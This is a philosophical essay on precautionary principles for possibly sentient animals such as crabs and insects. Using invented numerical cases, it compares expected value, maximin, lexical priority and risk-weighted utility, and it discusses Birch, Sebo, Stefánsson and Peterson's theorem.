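The following cases compare expected value with a simple precautionary principle. The principle requires protection, whatever it costs, whenever the probability of sentience is above 5 per cent, and requires nothing below that. It is similar to Birch's 2017 principle, except that his threshold is based on experimental evidence instead of a probability. The cases use invented numbers and assume, for now, that everyone can measure harms and costs on the same scale.

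| Case | Probability of sentience (p) | Harm prevented if sentient (H) | Cost (C) | Expected harm prevented (p × H) | Threshold (C / H) | Expected value | Principle with a 5% bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 20 | 100 | 2% | Protect | Protect |
| 2 | 10% | 1,000 | 150 | 100 | 15% | Do not protect | Protect |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 150 | 1,000 | 0.015% | Protect | No protection required |

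Case 1 resembles compulsory stunning for crabs, where the precaution is cheap and both approaches lead to the same decision. In case 2, the animals are just as likely to be sentient, but protecting them costs more than the expected harm it would prevent. In case 3, the animals are very unlikely to be sentient, but the precaution would prevent enormous suffering if they are sentient.

Cases 2 and 3 show that precaution and expected value do not always lead to the same decisions. Ng can still say that they agree when people use the precautionary principle properly, but he means a principle whose threshold varies with costs and benefits, whereas Birch's 2017 principle has a fixed threshold.

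In case 2, the principle permits protecting the animals but forbids leaving them unprotected, even though that option has the highest expected value. The principle is therefore neither paralysing nor equivalent to cost-benefit analysis. It could still be wrong, since protecting the animals costs 150 units and prevents an expected harm of 100.

In case 3, expected value is more protective than the principle. The principle does not forbid protecting these animals, so a government could follow the principle above the bar and use expected value below it. This would satisfy Ng's request that the bar not be a necessary condition for action, and only cases like case 2 would remain in dispute.

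### What could justify departing from expected value

To justify departing from expected value in case 2, a defender of precaution has to accept the figures and still recommend protection. The defender might instead argue that the cost is exaggerated, perhaps because companies overstate the price of new equipment or because profits from cruelty should not count. But if the true cost is below 100, expected value also recommends protection.

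One possible reason is that the people who benefit from the risk are not the ones who would suffer. A hunter who sees something move in a bush should not shoot if there is a 10 per cent chance that it is a person, however much she wants the meat. The example resembles the problem of sentience because it is uncertain whether there is a victim. But not shooting also has the higher expected value, since a person's death is so much worse than a lost meal. To support protection in case 2, the example would need a benefit greater than the expected harm, and then it is much less obvious that she should not shoot. The defender could also give grave harms priority over smaller losses, or be averse to risk, but either view needs its own defence.

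In case 3, the defender has to explain why a government should pass up an expected gain of 850 units. The most plausible explanation is that nobody knows whether the probability is 0.1 per cent. If it were 0.01 per cent, expected value would recommend doing nothing. The evidence might also be too thin to show which precautions would help. These are reasons to doubt the calculation, but if the figures are reliable, it is hard to see why a government should refuse to spend 150 units to prevent an expected harm of 1,000.

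Expected value sometimes favours more research over either protecting the animals now or ignoring them. Suppose a study could settle whether the animals in case 2 are sentient before they came to much harm. The government would then protect them only if they were, which gives a 10 per cent chance of gaining 850 units, an expected value of 85. Commissioning the study would be the best option if it cost less than 85. This gives an expected-value reason for Birch's provision for urgent research in disputed cases. A real study probably wouldn't settle the question, so it would be worth less than 85, but it might still be worth its cost.

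### Can people accept the principle without being utilitarians?

Birch sympathises with Ng's view, including the idea that maximising expected welfare should be the overarching goal of animal welfare policy. He says that one can treat his own evidence bar as a rule of thumb for judging whether the probability of sentience has passed Ng's threshold. On this view, protecting the animals in case 2 is a mistake that sometimes results from following a useful rule.

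But he doesn't think people have to accept the principle for Ng's reason. It expresses the common-sense idea of giving an animal the benefit of the doubt, and people with different ethical theories can support it. He wants a principle more general than a rule about one animal but more specific than "Maximize expected utility!", because he thinks policy-makers in Britain and the European Union need one.

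People can support precaution without sharing Ng's values. This is a good reply to the claim that precaution and cost-benefit analysis must have the same justification. Ng assumes that only welfare has value in itself. He holds that life without welfare has no value, and that if every living thing suffered perpetually, it would be better to kill them all instantly and painlessly. Someone who finds this abhorrent can still think that cooks should stun crabs. Ng claims only to have given the best justification for precaution, so he can accept that there are others.

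A non-utilitarian can still use expected value. Someone who thinks that boiling a sentient crab violates a duty could decide how serious the violation would be and multiply that by the probability that the crab is sentient. She would be maximising expected value without assuming that only welfare matters.

A duty could also lead to a different verdict. Birch suggests that the general duty to protect animals from unnecessary suffering might be the basis for a more specific duty to give "special priority" to credible risks of serious harm. If the priority were strong enough, it would require protection in case 2. But the general duty covers only unnecessary suffering, and someone who thinks 150 units is too much to give up for protection could say that the suffering in case 2 is necessary. People would have to settle that disagreement before using the duty to decide the case.

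### Is there a common scale for crabs and people?

The three cases put suffering and costs in the same units, a step Birch wants governments to be able to avoid. He asks how much, and in what ways, a person would have to benefit to offset one crab's suffering.

Dusel and Wieck (2025), in *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, reviewed 73 publications to see how researchers count animals' welfare for its own sake. Governments rarely assign that welfare a monetary value. Most cost-benefit analyses ignore effects on animals or count only how those effects matter to people, for example through producers' costs or what consumers would pay for better treatment. When a policy's main purpose is to help animals, analysts in Britain and the European Union consider the animals' own perspective, but they describe the effects in words or non-monetary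 units.

Researchers who do value animal welfare in money disagree widely, even about chickens, whose sentience is much less controversial than crabs'. Dusel and Wieck converted three studies' results into euros per kilogram of conventionally produced chicken meat. Espinosa and Treich value the loss of welfare at about €17 or €62, depending on when they consider a chicken's life no longer worth living. Rusman and colleagues put it at €22, while Kuruc and McFadden's figures imply more than €4,100. Kuruc and McFadden assume that a farm animal's welfare equals that of a person living on a dollar a day, and acknowledge that this is rather arbitrary.

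One difficulty is deciding how much a chicken can feel compared with a human. Estimates based on the number of neurons range from about 0.000003 to 0.017 of the human capacity. Bob Fischer's median estimate, based on a long list of cognitive and emotional traits, is 0.332, more than 100,000 times the lowest figure. Surveys of the public also give widely different answers. In a Swedish survey, 49 per cent of respondents said animal suffering should count as much as human suffering, while Americans in another survey on average equated one person's suffering with that of more than 8,000 farm animals.

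These disagreements affect some decisions but not others. Compared with conventional farming, organic farming reduces a chicken's loss of welfare by €1.83 per kilogram of meat on one of Espinosa and Treich's assumptions and by €16.04 on the other. If organic farming cost an extra €1 per kilogram, it would be worthwhile on both assumptions. If it cost an extra €5, it would be worthwhile only on the second, and the analyst would have to choose between the assumptions or report both answers.

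Birch is therefore right that a government could spend a long time arguing about a common scale. Dusel and Wieck describe the attempt to put a monetary value on animals' own welfare as "still in its infancy", and think its difficulties "should not hold up progress in animal welfare policymaking". They consider verbal descriptions and non-monetary figures a reasonable basis for decisions. This supports Birch's claim that precaution and cost-benefit analysis are different procedures. It also shows that their verdicts can differ, since the precautionary principle gives a single answer even when cost-benefit analysis gives several.

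But the review doesn't show that a common scale is impossible. Dusel and Wieck recommend repeating the calculation with different assumptions, which would be enough to support low-cost precautions. They also point out that methods without a common scale leave it unclear whether a policy's benefits outweigh its costs. Birch's principle doesn't remove this problem. He can defend protecting decapods without numbers, but he still has to compare their suffering with what people would lose.

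### Acting before anyone has finished the calculation

Birch also defends the principle as a shortcut for urgent cases, and compares sentience with climate change in this respect. He warns that if a government leaves an animal out of its welfare law, decades could pass before anyone looks at the question again.

Expected value can support a shortcut of this kind. Suppose the figures in the table are annual, and an official knows only that she faces either case 1 or case 2. Each year without protection loses 80 units of expected value in case 1, and each year of protection wastes 50 in case 2. If she cannot find out which case it is, she should protect the animals as long as the chance of case 1 is more than 50/130, or about 38 per cent. She doesn't have to wait for an exact figure for the cost.

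The shortcut is a different procedure from cost-benefit analysis, but it can have the same justification. Ng accepts the precautionary principle as a way of maximising expected welfare "in the absence of information allowing for more precision". He and Birch disagree mainly about what to do once better information is available. If the official learns that she is dealing with case 2, she no longer needs a shortcut, and its convenience is no reason to spend 150 units to prevent an expected harm of 100. The reply explains why the principle might sometimes depart from expected value by accident, but it does not justify departing from it knowingly.

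### Giving animals full weight or expected weight

A precautionary principle can also count costs in full and still differ from an expected value principle. *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (Sebo 2018) compares three principles for treating beings that might be sentient. An "incautionary" principle permits people to treat them as non-sentient, a precautionary principle requires treating them as sentient, and an expected value principle multiplies the moral value they would have if sentient by the probability that they are. Sebo considers the precautionary and expected value principles more plausible than the incautionary one.

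His precautionary principle would count the harm in case 2 as 1,000 units instead of 100, so it would support a precaution costing 150. It need not support one costing 1,500, but the principle in the table would. Someone can therefore weigh costs against benefits and still protect the animals in case 2, but they have to explain why a 10 per cent chance of sentience should count as much as certainty.

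Sebo has remained neutral on whether expected value already explains what precaution recommends. Sebo (2022) argues in *Moral Circle Explosion* that caution in cases of doubt implies that many beings have at least some moral standing, and that people's duties grow with the number of possibly sentient beings they affect. In *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, Sebo (2024) summarises his later book *The Moral Circle*, where he says that beings with at least a one in a thousand chance of mattering morally should receive at least some consideration. He leaves open whether a higher chance earns more consideration, and whether a one in a million chance earns any.

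This neutrality helps persuade people that many animals deserve consideration, since supporters of both approaches can agree. Sebo's threshold would also include the animals in case 3, which the 5 per cent bar leaves out. But it does not determine how much anyone should spend on them. In case 2, a government has to choose between full weight and expected weight, because only full weight favours protection.

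Very small probabilities become a problem when the numbers of animals are very large. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the number of insects at about ten billion billion, and consider the possibility that each has at least one-millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain. If each has exactly one-millionth, and moral concern is proportional to that capacity, insects together matter as much as ten trillion people, more than 1,000 times the world's population. If there is only a one in a thousand chance of this, and otherwise insects feel nothing, their expected weight is that of ten billion people, still more than the number alive. A one in a million chance would give them the expected weight of ten million people.

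Sebo's unanswered question about one in a million chances therefore matters. If people ignore every probability below one in a thousand, insects could outweigh humanity when their chance of being sentient is just above that threshold, yet count for nothing when it is just below. If people count every probability, however small, remote possibilities about very numerous creatures could dominate their decisions.

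The totals can mislead, though, because H includes only the harm that a given precaution would prevent. Nobody knows how to improve the lives of most wild insects, so their numbers alone do not make any policy worthwhile. Sebo also notes that people disagree about whether large groups matter more than small ones. Still, rules about pesticides or insect farming could affect enormous numbers of animals, and expected value might then require large human sacrifices. An evidence bar avoids this only for animals below it, and Birch already classes adult insects as sentience candidates.

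### When precaution should give way to probability

In *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, Shriver (2020) proposes using precaution for some decisions and probabilities for others. He imagines a fire at an agricultural research facility where firefighters have time to save only one group of animals. Each animal they save will live another two months. The probabilities of sentience are invented, and he assumes that all the animals would have equally intense experiences if they are sentient.

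| Group | Number of animals | Probability of sentience | Expected number of sentient animals saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Chickens | 15 | 80% | 12 |
| Fish | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Ants | 70 | 10% | 7 |

If all four kinds of animal clear the evidence bar and the firefighters then count them equally, they should save the ants. If they instead use probabilities of sentience, they should save the fish, and the ants come last. Shriver observes that Birch's principle was not meant for choices like this, so it would be unfair to say it gives the wrong answer. But the example shows what a government loses if it ignores how far the evidence exceeds the bar. Another of his examples is a choice between saving 99 cows and saving 100 chickens, where the evidence of sentience is much stronger for cows. Saving one more animal is surely not a good enough reason to choose the chickens.

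Shriver would use precaution to give animals basic legal protection, and also when wrongly denying sentience could do great harm and wrongly attributing it would do relatively little. When the harms are more comparable, he would consider rough probabilities, the number of animals and the size of the harms, alongside other considerations such as rights. A government that cannot afford to protect crabs, octopuses and insects all at once could then compare how much each precaution was likely to achieve.

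He recognises that probabilities are subjective estimates and that people may adopt somebody else's figure without checking the reasoning behind it. But the numbers of animals sometimes differ so much that the exact probabilities hardly matter. The United States slaughters about 205 times as many broiler chickens as cows, so a slightly lower probability of sentience for chickens would make little difference to the comparison.

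Shriver's proposal is sensible, but it does little to distinguish precaution from expected value. When wrongly denying sentience would be far worse than wrongly attributing it, H is much larger than C, so the threshold is low and expected value will usually recommend protection too, as it does in case 1. In case 2, H is less than seven times C. If that makes the harms comparable, Shriver would use probabilities, and expected value recommends against protection. If the precaution in case 2 is instead a basic legal protection, he would grant it once the evidence met the required standard. That would depart from expected value, and he would need to explain why basic protections are worth more than the suffering they can be expected to prevent.

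## Decision rules that give grave risks priority over costs

In the second of the three cases, a precaution costing 150 units would prevent a loss of 1,000 if the animals are sentient. The chance that they are is only 10 per cent, so leaving them unprotected has the higher expected value. Anyone who wants to protect them anyway needs a rule that departs from expected value here without also forbidding the precaution. Such a rule would refute premise 2 of the dilemma, because it would not forbid every credibly risky option.

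### Choosing the option with the best worst outcome

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In case 2, the worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 without protection and a loss of 150 with it. Protection is therefore the maximin choice, and would be even if the chance of sentience were one in a million.

Few people think anyone should always follow maximin. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with a terrible job who could have a wonderful one in Chicago if he flew there at once. Under maximin, he should stay in New York because the plane might crash. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using maximin only when people lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. He adapted these conditions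 from John Rawls and added that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes invented catastrophes.

If the figure of 10 per cent is reliable, case 2 does not meet these conditions. Suppose instead that it is only an official's guess. The most she could gain by refusing the precaution is the 150 units it costs, so the rule applies only if she cares little about them. That is plausible if they represent a slightly higher price for crab, but much less so if they represent a delay to medical research. Whether the rule applies therefore depends partly on a judgement about costs.

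Maximin is also very sensitive to side effects. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the precaution goes wrong and causes a total loss of 2,000. Its expected loss rises only from 150 to about 152, but its worst outcome is now worse than the loss of 1,000 risked by leaving the animals unprotected, so maximin recommends leaving them unprotected. Gardiner could say that his restricted rule does not apply here, since neither option guarantees an acceptable minimum. The rule would then avoid this bad recommendation, but the government would have no guidance in the kind of case Sunstein had in mind, where the precaution has risks of its own.

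A milder rule, gamma-maximin, is less sensitive to remote side effects. The philosopher Rush Stewart (2024) discusses it in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, along with other rules for people who have a range of reasonable probabilities instead of a single figure. Someone using gamma-maximin calculates each option's expected value at every probability in the range, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If reasonable estimates of the chance of sentience run from 5 to 20 per cent, doing nothing has an expected loss of up to 200, so an official following the rule spends 150 on protection. If the estimates go no higher than 12 per cent, the expected loss is at most 120, so the official does not spend the 150. In effect, the official applies the usual 15 per cent threshold to the highest reasonable estimate. The remote side effect adds only about 2 units to the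 expected loss, so it hardly matters.

Stewart also considers applying gamma-maximin only to options that have the highest expected value on at least one reasonable probability. With a range of 5 to 20 per cent, both options qualify, because doing nothing is best below 15 per cent and protection is best above it. Gamma-maximin then favours protection. This procedure would never select a precaution that had lower expected value than doing nothing on every reasonable probability.

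These rules are useful when people cannot agree on a probability, which is common with sentience. But if everyone accepts the 10 per cent figure, both rules give the same answer as expected value. They give no reason to protect the animals in case 2 as it stands.

### Reducing the chance of grave harm before counting costs

The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed a rule in 2021 that puts caution first. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, extended it to choices between several possible catastrophes, and between catastrophic and ordinary risks. The rule needs a threshold that separates grave harm from ordinary harm. Each option then receives two scores:

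EU₁ = −(probability of grave harm)

EU₂ = expected value of the ordinary costs and benefits

Lexical priority means choosing the option with the higher EU₁ and comparing EU₂ only to break a tie. The name comes from the ordering of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

Suppose that a loss of 1,000 is grave and a loss of 150 is ordinary. In case 2, doing nothing has an EU₁ of −0.1 and the precaution has an EU₁ of 0, so the rule recommends the precaution. If the precaution has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 2,000, its EU₁ falls to −0.001. Both options now carry a grave risk, and strong precaution would forbid both, but the rule still recommends the precaution because its EU₁ is higher. Lexical priority is therefore a counterexample to premise 2.

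But lexical priority accepts any ordinary cost for the smallest reduction in grave risk. Suppose the precaution costs 150 units and reduces the chance of grave harm only from 10 per cent to 9.999 per cent. The rule still requires it, even though it reduces the expected harm by just a hundredth of a unit. The rule considers ordinary costs only when options carry exactly the same grave risk, which is rare because almost any policy slightly changes the chance of some grave harm. A government that followed the rule strictly would therefore hardly ever compare ordinary costs.

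The simple version also ignores how grave a harm is. In case 2, a precaution with a 9 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100,000 would rank above doing nothing, because 9 per cent is less than 10 per cent. Steel and Bartha's version allows for several equally bad catastrophes and minimises their expected number. A government using it could count a loss of 100,000 as 100 catastrophes of 1,000 each, and would then reject this precaution.

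In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson (2024) finds it very hard to believe that no benefit could ever outweigh any chance of a catastrophe. He grants that the rule may still be useful in practice, which is part of Bartha and DesRoches's defence of it. When information is poor, working out exact probabilities can be futile, and a simple rule may produce better decisions than an unreliable calculation. Like Birch's defence of his principle as a shortcut, this argument supports caution when nobody knows the figures, but not in case 2.

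Stefánsson's own objection concerns the threshold for grave harm. He imagines a government deciding whether to lock down the economy during a pandemic. Its health experts agree that without a lockdown, at most x − 1 extra patients will need intensive care, and the government decides that the economic benefits of staying open justify this. Then the least trustworthy expert arrives late and predicts x patients, the number that counts as catastrophic. Because he might be right, no economic benefit can now justify staying open, even though one more patient makes the situation only slightly worse.

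The same thing happens in case 2 if grave harm starts at exactly 1,000 units. If the animals would lose 999, the harm is ordinary, so the government compares an expected loss of 99.9 with a cost of 150 and does nothing. If they would lose 1,000, it must protect them at any ordinary cost. A vague threshold could avoid this jump, but Stefánsson argues that the rule may then recommend A over B, B over C and C over A, or permit no option at all, which would be paralysis again.

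Stefánsson accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that some catastrophes, such as human extinction, have a natural threshold. But lexical priority for grave suffering needs a threshold too, and suffering varies in intensity, duration and the number of animals affected. Even if sentience has a natural threshold, because every creature either feels something or feels nothing, that doesn't determine when suffering becomes grave.

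Violations of human rights or dignity can also count as grave. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) developed a more general lexical model that includes ethical catastrophes, partly because they worry that some precautions may amount to discrimination, such as some countries' exclusion of men who have sex with men from donating blood to guard against HIV. Including ethical catastrophes would limit what a government could impose on people to protect crabs, but not how much it had to spend.

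### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak published in 2013, avoids these extremes. It starts from an option's worst outcome and adds the possible improvements, but gives them less weight than their probability. When an option has only two possible outcomes, its score is:

worst outcome + w(probability of the better outcome) × (difference between the outcomes)

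The function w represents the chooser's attitude to risk. If w leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use the square of the probability. In case 2, there is a 90 per cent chance that the animals are not sentient, so doing nothing scores

−1,000 + 0.9² × 1,000 = −190.

The precaution costs 150 whatever happens, so it scores −150 and the rule recommends it. The chooser in effect treats a 10 per cent chance of sentience as a 19 per cent chance.

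This rule overrides expected value only up to a point. It justifies a cost of up to 190 units to protect the animals, but not 200. It justifies a cost of only about 0.02 units, not 150, to reduce the chance of grave harm from 10 per cent to 9.999 per cent. A 0.1 per cent chance of losing 2,000 lowers the precaution's score to about −154, which is still better than −190.

| Rule | What it compares | Doing nothing | Precaution | Choice in case 2 | Choice if the precaution has a 0.1% chance of losing 2,000 |
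|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Average outcome | −100 | −150 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Maximin | Worst outcome | −1,000 | −150 | Protect | Do nothing |
| Lexical priority | Chance of grave harm | 10% | 0% | Protect | Protect |
| Risk-weighted utility (squared) | Average with extra weight on bad outcomes | −190 | −150 | Protect | Protect |

Risk-weighted utility is the most plausible rule in the table for someone who wants to protect the animals. It is neither paralysing nor equivalent to cost-benefit analysis. But it still requires people to weigh suffering and costs on one scale, which is the procedure Birch hoped to avoid. A critic could fairly describe the procedure as cost-benefit analysis with a correction for risk, though the correction changes the verdict.

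The verdict also depends on how cautious the chooser is, and the theory does not determine how cautious she should be. If she raises the probability to the power of 1.5 instead of squaring it, doing nothing scores about −146 and the rule recommends leaving the animals unprotected.

One argument against any such correction is that governments make many decisions, so their good and bad luck should even out. Suppose a government faces 100 separate choices like case 2, each about a different kind of animal, and whether one kind is sentient is independent of whether another is. Protecting them all costs 15,000. Leaving them all unprotected has an expected loss of 10,000 and only about a 4 per cent chance of turning out worse than protecting them. A government that knew this would have little reason to insure against each risk separately.

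The argument fails when the risks are correlated. If a government makes 100 decisions on the assumption that crabs are not sentient, and they are, it will have been wrong 100 times. Related animals are also likely to be alike in whether they are sentient. Uncertainty about sentience is therefore one of the better cases for risk aversion, because a government cannot count on its mistakes to cancel out.

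### Peterson's theorem

Peterson's theorem of 2006 appears to count against all rules that put precaution first. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, explains its strongest version, in which the following four conditions contradict each other:

1. Precaution: if one option is sufficiently more likely than another to have a grave outcome, people should prefer the less risky one, provided that the two grave outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
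2. Archimedes: if a worse ordinary outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some non-negligible fall in the chance of a grave outcome exactly makes up for it.
3. Dominance: if one option does at least as well as another whatever the facts turn out to be, people do not prefer the other.
4. Total order: people can rank all the options consistently, so that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.

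The conditions require people to compare likelihoods, but not to assign exact probabilities. Peterson considers the last three conditions reasonable, so he rejects the one about precaution. He concludes that a precautionary principle can guide what people believe or how they go about deciding, but not which option they choose.

Boyer-Kassem objects that Peterson assumes people know all the possible outcomes. Many defenders of precaution think it matters most when people don't know them, as when manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons and nobody suspected that the chemicals would damage the ozone layer. The objection has some force in environmental policy but little in the case of crabs, because we already know the main possibilities are that boiling causes a crab pain and that it does not.

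Another objection is that Peterson's version of precaution takes into account only the most likely grave outcome of each option. Boyer-Kassem imagines two ways of repairing a leak at a nuclear power plant, either of which might kill the repair team. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first method can go fatally wrong in one way, with a probability of 5 per cent, and the second in eight mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 2 per cent. Peterson's condition favours the second method because 2 is less than 5, even though that method has a 16 per cent chance of killing the team, compared with 5 per cent for the first.

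In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson replies that the eight ways of going wrong should count as one possibility because they lead to the same outcome. He admits that the condition may still give bad advice when the grave outcomes differ, and suggests restricting it to choices where each option has only one grave outcome. This seems enough to save the theorem, because a general precautionary principle is false if it implies something false about simple cases.

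Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is to the Archimedes condition, which Peterson introduced specifically for this theorem. Under this condition, some reduction in grave risk is worth exactly as much as some ordinary benefit. People who think grave harms belong to a different category will deny this. Boyer-Kassem thinks the contradiction is unsurprising because the condition and the precautionary principle express opposite views.

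### What remains after relaxing the assumptions

Steel makes a similar objection to the Archimedes condition. When people can only call evidence "strong" or "minimal" and outcomes "good" or "poor", any claim about which changes exactly balance is arbitrary. Stefánsson's version of the theorem answers this objection by requiring only that some ordinary benefit at least make up for some increase in grave risk. He thinks most people already accept this. For example, they support AI research despite warnings of catastrophe because they expect benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and more accurate diagnoses.

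Stefánsson then asks how a precautionary rule could permit trade-offs of this kind. One way is to ignore small differences in grave risk. Suppose that in case 2 the government could also take a half-measure, which costs 75 and reduces the chance of grave harm to 5 per cent. The rule ranks the less risky of two options higher if their chances of grave harm differ by at least 6 percentage points, and otherwise ranks them by expected loss. The expected losses are 150 for full protection, 125 for the half-measure and 100 for doing nothing. The half-measure's chance of grave harm is only 5 points from that of each other option, so the rule ranks it above full protection and below doing nothing. But the rule also ranks full protection above doing nothing, because their chances of grave harm differ by 10 points, so every option ranks below another.

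Another way is to ignore any grave risk below a threshold. This avoids cycles but makes it unsafe to judge activities separately. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent, and two companies each want to start a practice with a 3 per cent chance of causing grave harm. Each practice is acceptable on its own. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes grave harm is about 5.9 per cent, so the two together are unacceptable. A government that considers applications as they arrive will approve both unless it can foresee every later application. Stefánsson's examples are farm chemicals and branches of the economy, but licences for new kinds of animal farming would raise the same problem.

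A threshold of this type may be too lenient when two practices affect the same animal. When both would hurt crabs only if crabs are sentient, approving the second may double the possible suffering while leaving the chance of grave harm at 3 per cent. The government would have to consider the amount of harm as well as its probability.

Stewart generalises the theorem further. He drops dominance and total order completely, and does not assume that people can compare the value of every pair of options, or even the likelihood of every pair of events. Two results remain. One concerns rules that treat options as equally acceptable whenever they are equally likely to lead to grave harm. Suppose two precautions each have a 1 per cent chance of causing grave harm, but the loss would probably be 1,000 with the first and 2,000 with the second. Such a rule treats the two as equally acceptable, although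 the first is plainly better. Stewart acknowledges that a defender of precaution might let other considerations decide in these cases, and the severity of the harm is an obvious one.

His other result is harder to avoid but less surprising. It combines a version of Peterson's condition about precaution with the claim that, in at least one pair of options, the option sufficiently more likely to cause grave harm is still acceptable, and these contradict each other almost immediately. The result shows that someone who accepts even one such trade-off cannot also hold that a sufficient increase in grave risk always rules an option out. It does not show that precaution is incoherent in itself.

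### Which condition to reject

A defender of precaution about sentience has to give up some assumption. Dropping the requirement that people can rank every pair of options does not help, because Stewart's results do not depend on it. Dropping transitivity would avoid the contradiction, but only by accepting circular rankings like the one above, which is a poor answer to a charge of paralysis. Dominance is very plausible, and rejecting it would not remove the conflict.

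One option is to reject trade-offs between grave and ordinary harms, as lexical priority does. Stefánsson grants that someone who does this can treat his results as a guide to what precaution commits them to, and Steel interprets the results this way. But Birch could hardly take this option, because his test of reasonable necessity allows trade-offs. A rule that allowed none might even require a ban on driving to protect insects, which he expects citizens to reject.

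It is better to reject Peterson's condition about precaution. Peterson claims that no advocate of precaution could reasonably deny it, but risk-weighted utility violates it. This rule gives more weight than expected value does to a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000, yet accepts that chance if avoiding it means losing 200. It also ranks the options consistently and satisfies dominance. Peterson could reply that the rule is not a precautionary principle, since a large enough benefit can always outweigh a grave risk. That may be right about the term, but the rule still answers the dilemma, because it sometimes forbids the option with the highest expected value and always permits another when it does.

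Someone who prefers a threshold could instead accept that risks judged acceptable separately may be unacceptable together. Stefánsson concedes that many other rules have this problem when small harms accumulate. A licensing authority could keep a running total of the risks it had approved, but it might then deny later applicants permission for practices no worse than those it had already allowed.

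### Kinds of risk aversion, and whose should count

The mathematics does not explain why a government should be risk-averse about sentience. The answer depends on which form of risk aversion is meant, as Żuradzki pointed out to Birch, and he also asks "Whose attitudes?" in the subtitle of his commentary. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* describes three forms. Outcome aversion means giving special consideration to avoiding the worst cases. Difference-making aversion means giving special consideration to ensuring that an action improves on the status quo. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for reducing ignorance and choosing actions with predictable outcomes.

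In case 2, outcome aversion supports protection, as the score of −190 for doing nothing shows, but difference-making aversion opposes it. Compared with doing nothing, the precaution has a 10 per cent chance of making things 850 units better and a 90 per cent chance of wasting 150. The expected difference is −50, but squaring the probability of success lowers the score to −150 + 0.1² × 1,000 = −140. Someone with this attitude might refuse even a precaution that cost 20, like the one in case 1, because it would still probably achieve nothing. Its score would be −20 + 0.1² × 1,000 = −10, although its expected difference is 80.

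Ambiguity aversion could support either side, so a recommendation to be "risk-averse" does not settle what to do about crabs. If the chance of sentience is between 5 and 20 per cent, protection has a predictable total loss of 150, while doing nothing has an expected loss of between 50 and 200, which favours protection. But if an official considers what the money will achieve, the precaution's expected net benefit ranges from −100 to 50, while doing nothing has a net benefit of zero. She might prefer to spend the money on chickens, whose sentience is much less doubtful, or on research.

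One reason to prefer outcome aversion comes from Hilary Greaves and colleagues, who object that people averse to making no difference care about their own role in bringing about good results, when they should care about the results. This objection seems right if the question is how much suffering there will be. Governments also often have good reason to spend money on measures that will probably achieve nothing, though a taxpayer might say she is entitled not to have her money spent that way. Most flood defences, for example, do nothing in most years, and people still think they are worth having.

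It is harder to say whose outcome aversion should guide the decision. People's own attitudes seem to settle how cautious they should be with their own money. But someone investing a friend's money would usually be more careful than with her own, unless the friend had agreed to the risk. Crabs cannot agree to a risk, which is a reason for caution on their behalf. But the fishmongers who would pay for the precaution may not have agreed to it either, and their loss is certain.

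A government cannot solve this by choosing as the crab would, because a crab has a point of view only if it is sentient. If it is, it faces a certain loss of 1,000 and would want protection even if that placed almost any burden on people. Adopting its point of view therefore means treating it as certainly sentient, which is Sebo's precautionary principle and not an attitude to risk. The only attitudes to risk available are human ones, and these differ. In case 2, people who square the probabilities would take the precaution, but those who raise them to the power of 1.5 would not.

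## Precaution as a duty about how decisions are made

Two officials with different attitudes to risk may disagree about case 2, though both have thought about the animals. A third might leave the animals unprotected simply because nobody has proved that they feel anything. On the procedural reading of precaution, only the third has done something wrong. Under this reading, officials must not decide in certain ways, such as by citing scientific uncertainty as grounds for delay, but which option they choose depends on other considerations.

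### From Steel's meta-norm to Birch's duty to consider

Steel's version, which he calls the meta-precautionary principle, requires decision-makers to avoid decision rules that scientific uncertainty can paralyse, according to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. This differs from the paralysis in Sunstein's examples, where a principle forbids every option. Steel is worried about governments that wait for conclusive evidence while a harmful practice continues.

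Governments already issue rules about how officials may decide. The review's example is an order Ronald Reagan signed in February 1981, which required a cost-benefit analysis before any new federal regulation was approved. Steel's principle, by contrast, counts against relying only on cost-benefit analysis, if that means no precaution is justified until someone can show that its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Without an agreed probability that crabs feel pain, an agency might never be able to show this for a rule against boiling them, and the practice would continue.

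Steel also uses the meta-precautionary principle to explain why tailored principles, with a separate one for each kind of risk, all count as precautionary. He says they share a commitment to the meta-precautionary principle. Without some such explanation, the label "precautionary" could apply to almost anything.

Klein applied this idea to animals in 2017. If precaution is a meta-norm, it requires a legislature not to wait for certainty about decapods, but it doesn't specify what the law should contain. He therefore expected the resulting laws to be crude. To help decide their content, he suggested a parallel with the ethics of studying looted artefacts.

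The second principle of Birch's 2024 framework also concerns how decisions are made. Under this principle, it is reckless or negligent not to consider proportionate precautions for a sentience candidate. Birch says that the principle endorses Steel's norm, because it also requires people to reach a policy decision rather than leave the matter unresolved indefinitely.

Birch explains the two kinds of fault with the example of someone who slaughters crabs. She is negligent if she misses a realistic possibility of suffering because she never looked at the evidence, and reckless if she accepts that the possibility is realistic but refuses to take proportionate steps. Her personal belief that crabs feel nothing is no defence, because if it were, the duty would bind only people who already agreed with it.

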